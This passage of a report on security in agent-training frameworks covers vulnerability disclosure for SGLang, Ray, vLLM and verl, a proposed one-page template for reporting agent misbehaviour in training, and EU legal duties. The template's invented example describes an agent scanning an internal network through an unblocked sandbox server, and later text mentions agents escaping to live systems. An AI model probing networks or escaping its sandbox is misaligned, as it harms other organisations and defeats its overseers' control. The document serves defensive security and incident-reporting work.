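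By July, though, the maintainers were already replacing pickle, as CERT/CC acknowledged. The entry for one of Orca's flaws, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-537* (2026), links to a change in SGLang's code and to version 0.5.10, which suggests that the maintainers fixed it. CERT/CC's 30 July notice links to six entries in the project's GitHub advisory section, so a private channel evidently existed, but communication failed.

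The number of reports may be part of the reason. vuln.today's *Sglang*, a page that aggregates vulnerability records, lists 39 flaws as of mid-November 2026. Eighteen date from the ten weeks after 11 September, or about one every four days. The page labels five of those 18 as patched, although one of the five repairs was still waiting for the maintainers' approval. Its labels may lag behind the project.

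The lack of communication harms users when advice goes out of date. In July, CERT/CC recommended turning off SGLang's pickle setting. An October entry on vuln.today reports that in versions up to 0.5.20 this does not remove the risk, because the replacement code can still load pickle data. Strangers can exploit this only in certain set-ups with an exposed address, so keeping the server on 127.0.0.1 still protects a team. But a team that changed the setting in July and read nothing afterwards would believe it had solved the problem.

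#### Ray's dispute over the missing login

By November 2023, Anyscale had fixed four of five reported flaws in Ray. It declined to count the fifth, the missing login, as a vulnerability "or even a bug". Anyscale and security companies mostly agreed on the facts but disagreed about the purpose of a CVE. Anyscale thought it marked a departure from Ray's intended design, while the security companies wanted a record of something attackers could use.

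The dispute resumed when Ray's login feature was released turned off by default. On 26 November 2025 VulnCheck gave this default its own CVE, and six days later the CVE programme withdrew it. *CVE-2025-34351*, the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists two reasons: the default was not a valid vulnerability under the "vendor's product security model", and the new entry conflicted with the one from 2023. NVD leaves rejected entries out of its ordinary search results. The disputed 2023 entry remains in the database, but its description names Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0. A team running version 2.52.0 with its default settings could easily conclude that the entry did not apply to it.

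vLLM's maintainers found a better way to refuse. In the advisory reproduced in OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration*, they wrote "we have decided not to fix this issue". They explained that the affected engine was already off by default and that a repair would require large changes, described which installations were at risk, and recommended a secure network. Anyscale could have published the same kind of advisory in 2023 without accepting that the missing login was a flaw. Users would then have had one official page with the affected versions and the remedy.

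#### verl

verl's maintainers did not answer the report about their maths grader, although the reporter had contacted them early, according to OSV's *verl's math_equal() Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution via Unsafe eval()* (2026), which describes the flaw as hard to exploit. Some months earlier, Snyk's automated page for version 0.7.0, which contained the flaw, had shown no known vulnerabilities and no security policy. A clean scan means only that nobody has published a flaw yet, and without a policy people are less likely to report one. The project may have added a policy since.

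### Publishing misbehaviour seen in training

Small teams publish almost nothing about misbehaviour in their runs. Verma describes the published record in this field as "the small fraction of runs that worked". A one-page report would help, even from a team with no time to write a paper. The entries below are invented.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Run | Eight-billion-parameter model, software repair, 204,800 rollouts |
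| What the agent did | Scanned the internal network in 31 rollouts of four tasks |
| Why it was possible | One of two sandbox servers had no outbound block |
| Who or what acted | The agent's own commands contain the scan, and it recurred in 3 of 40 repeats with clean packages |
| How the team noticed | A search for connection errors, nine hours after the first case |
| Harm to others | No connection left the team's network |
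| What would have limited it | Testing every server before each rollout |
| Share of rollouts checked | All by simple rules, 7 per cent by a second model |

The fourth row is the one that the public account of ROME lacks. The last row makes it possible to compare teams, and it also gives value to a report of no misbehaviour. If a team finds no serious act in N rollouts, and each rollout carries the same independent risk, the true rate is below about 3/N with 95 per cent confidence. For the example team:

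3 / 204,800 = about 1.5 in 100,000

This limit assumes that monitoring catches every bad rollout. The monitoring plan described earlier would catch only about 42 per cent of them, which raises the limit to 3.5 in 100,000. Misbehaviour also clusters by task, so the real uncertainty is larger. Even so, clean records from ten teams with similar tasks would together be much stronger evidence than any one team's record.

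Embarrassment is the most obvious reason not to report problems. A startup may fear losing customers, and a doctoral student may fear looking careless. The framework's maintainers could collect reports and publish them without names, though this would make the reports harder to verify. Teams could also begin by reporting attempts that a protection stopped, since these reflect well on the team and teach others nearly as much as attempts that succeeded.

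Legal exposure is a better reason for caution, because a public report may serve as evidence against the team if the agent entered another organisation's system. The team should tell that organisation and take legal advice before publishing. In the meantime, it can keep an internal record of what happened. Blocked attempts and damage to the team's own machines carry much less legal risk, and they probably make up most cases.

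A report is less likely to help copycats if it leaves out commands, addresses and unrepaired flaws. Attackers already know how to mine cryptocurrency on a stolen GPU. Future models may also learn from the text, which is a less familiar concern. MacDiarmid and colleagues used documents to teach a model about ways to cheat, so detailed instructions in a report could in principle do the same. One short report among billions of pages is unlikely to have much effect, but it can serve its purpose without those instructions.

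### Who else can carry the work

A university's computing centre can reduce these risks the most for the least effort, because twenty research groups would otherwise each build their own network block, and some would get it wrong. The centre can offer all of them one shared area with separate sandbox servers, a package mirror and blocked outbound traffic, and it often has staff who can respond at night. Red Hat's platform shows that much of this can be automated. The centre would then fill the role that Ray's documentation calls the platform provider, which a small group lacks.

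Cloud companies could offer startups the same in a ready-made training server with closed ports, no cloud identity and a spending alert. Some already publish guidance, such as the training guide from CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, on how to run model-written code in sandboxes. The advice is sound, though companies that sell sandboxes benefit from it.

A funder could include the $800 for the example team's separate sandbox server in a grant as an ordinary cost, and in return ask for the completed checklist as proof of protection before the first large run. A formal security certificate would cost a small group far more and provide little information about its agent.

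Conferences could require every paper that involves training an agent to include a short statement of where the model's code ran, what it could reach, how many rollouts the authors checked and what misbehaviour they found. Authors might all copy the same empty sentence, so conferences should require numbers. Reviewers should not mark down a paper for honestly reporting misbehaviour, or authors will learn to look for it less closely.

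### Legal duties in the European Union

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital elements, including software, on the EU market. According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. The European Commission published more than 80 pages of non-binding guidance in July 2026.

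Duties under the Act depend on a person's or organisation's role. The European Commission explains that the commercial rules generally do not cover free software that its makers do not monetise, and that people who only contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under the Act.

| Role | Duties under the Act |
|---|---|
| Individual contributor to another project | None |
| Organisation that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use (a "steward") | Security policy, cooperation with authorities, reporting |
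| Company that supplies the software commercially (a "manufacturer") | All the manufacturer's obligations |
| Team that only trains with the framework | None from that use alone |

The line between the second and third rows depends on money. Open Source For You reports that the guidance counts paid enterprise editions as commercial activity, along with donations that users effectively have to make to get the software or its essential updates. A company that offers a free framework and sells a paid version may therefore have different duties for each.

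Several training frameworks probably have stewards. Older slides in the Eclipse Foundation's *Cyber Resilience Act* give an example of a steward: a company that builds free software for its own use and then publishes it. ByteDance and Alibaba release their frameworks in a similar way. Whether either company is legally a steward depends on the details of its support. A university that publishes code with a paper and never maintains it seems unlikely to be a steward.

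The European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) requires stewards to document a policy for secure development and handling vulnerabilities. Stewards also have to report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. The compliance company Sorena interprets the Act to mean that the reporting duty has applied to stewards since September 2026 and that the other duties apply from December 2027, which fits the Act's general dates. The Commission confirms that stewards face no administrative fines.

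According to noze's *Cyber Resilience Act*, an early warning is due within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. A project that checks its messages once a week could miss the first two deadlines, so the sample policy treats flaws under attack separately. CISA listed Ray's browser flaw as exploited only 25 days before the reporting duty began, which shows how soon these deadlines could matter. The Linux Foundation's *How OSPOs Are Preparing Organizations for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* points stewards to a free checklist, a playbook and a 90-minute course.

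The EU's AI Act exempts some research. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is marketed or put into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. The first exclusion will often cover a university experiment, and the second will often cover a startup's training run until the startup releases the model.

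The Act is less clear about an agent in training that reaches a live system by accident. Its definition of real-world testing describes a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which fits an escaped agent poorly. In any case, the exclusions apply only to the AI Act, so laws against unauthorised access to computers still apply. If the agent has exposed personal data, EU data-protection law normally gives the responsible organisation 72 hours to notify the regulator. On the day it discovers such an incident, the example team should ask its university or a lawyer about deadlines.
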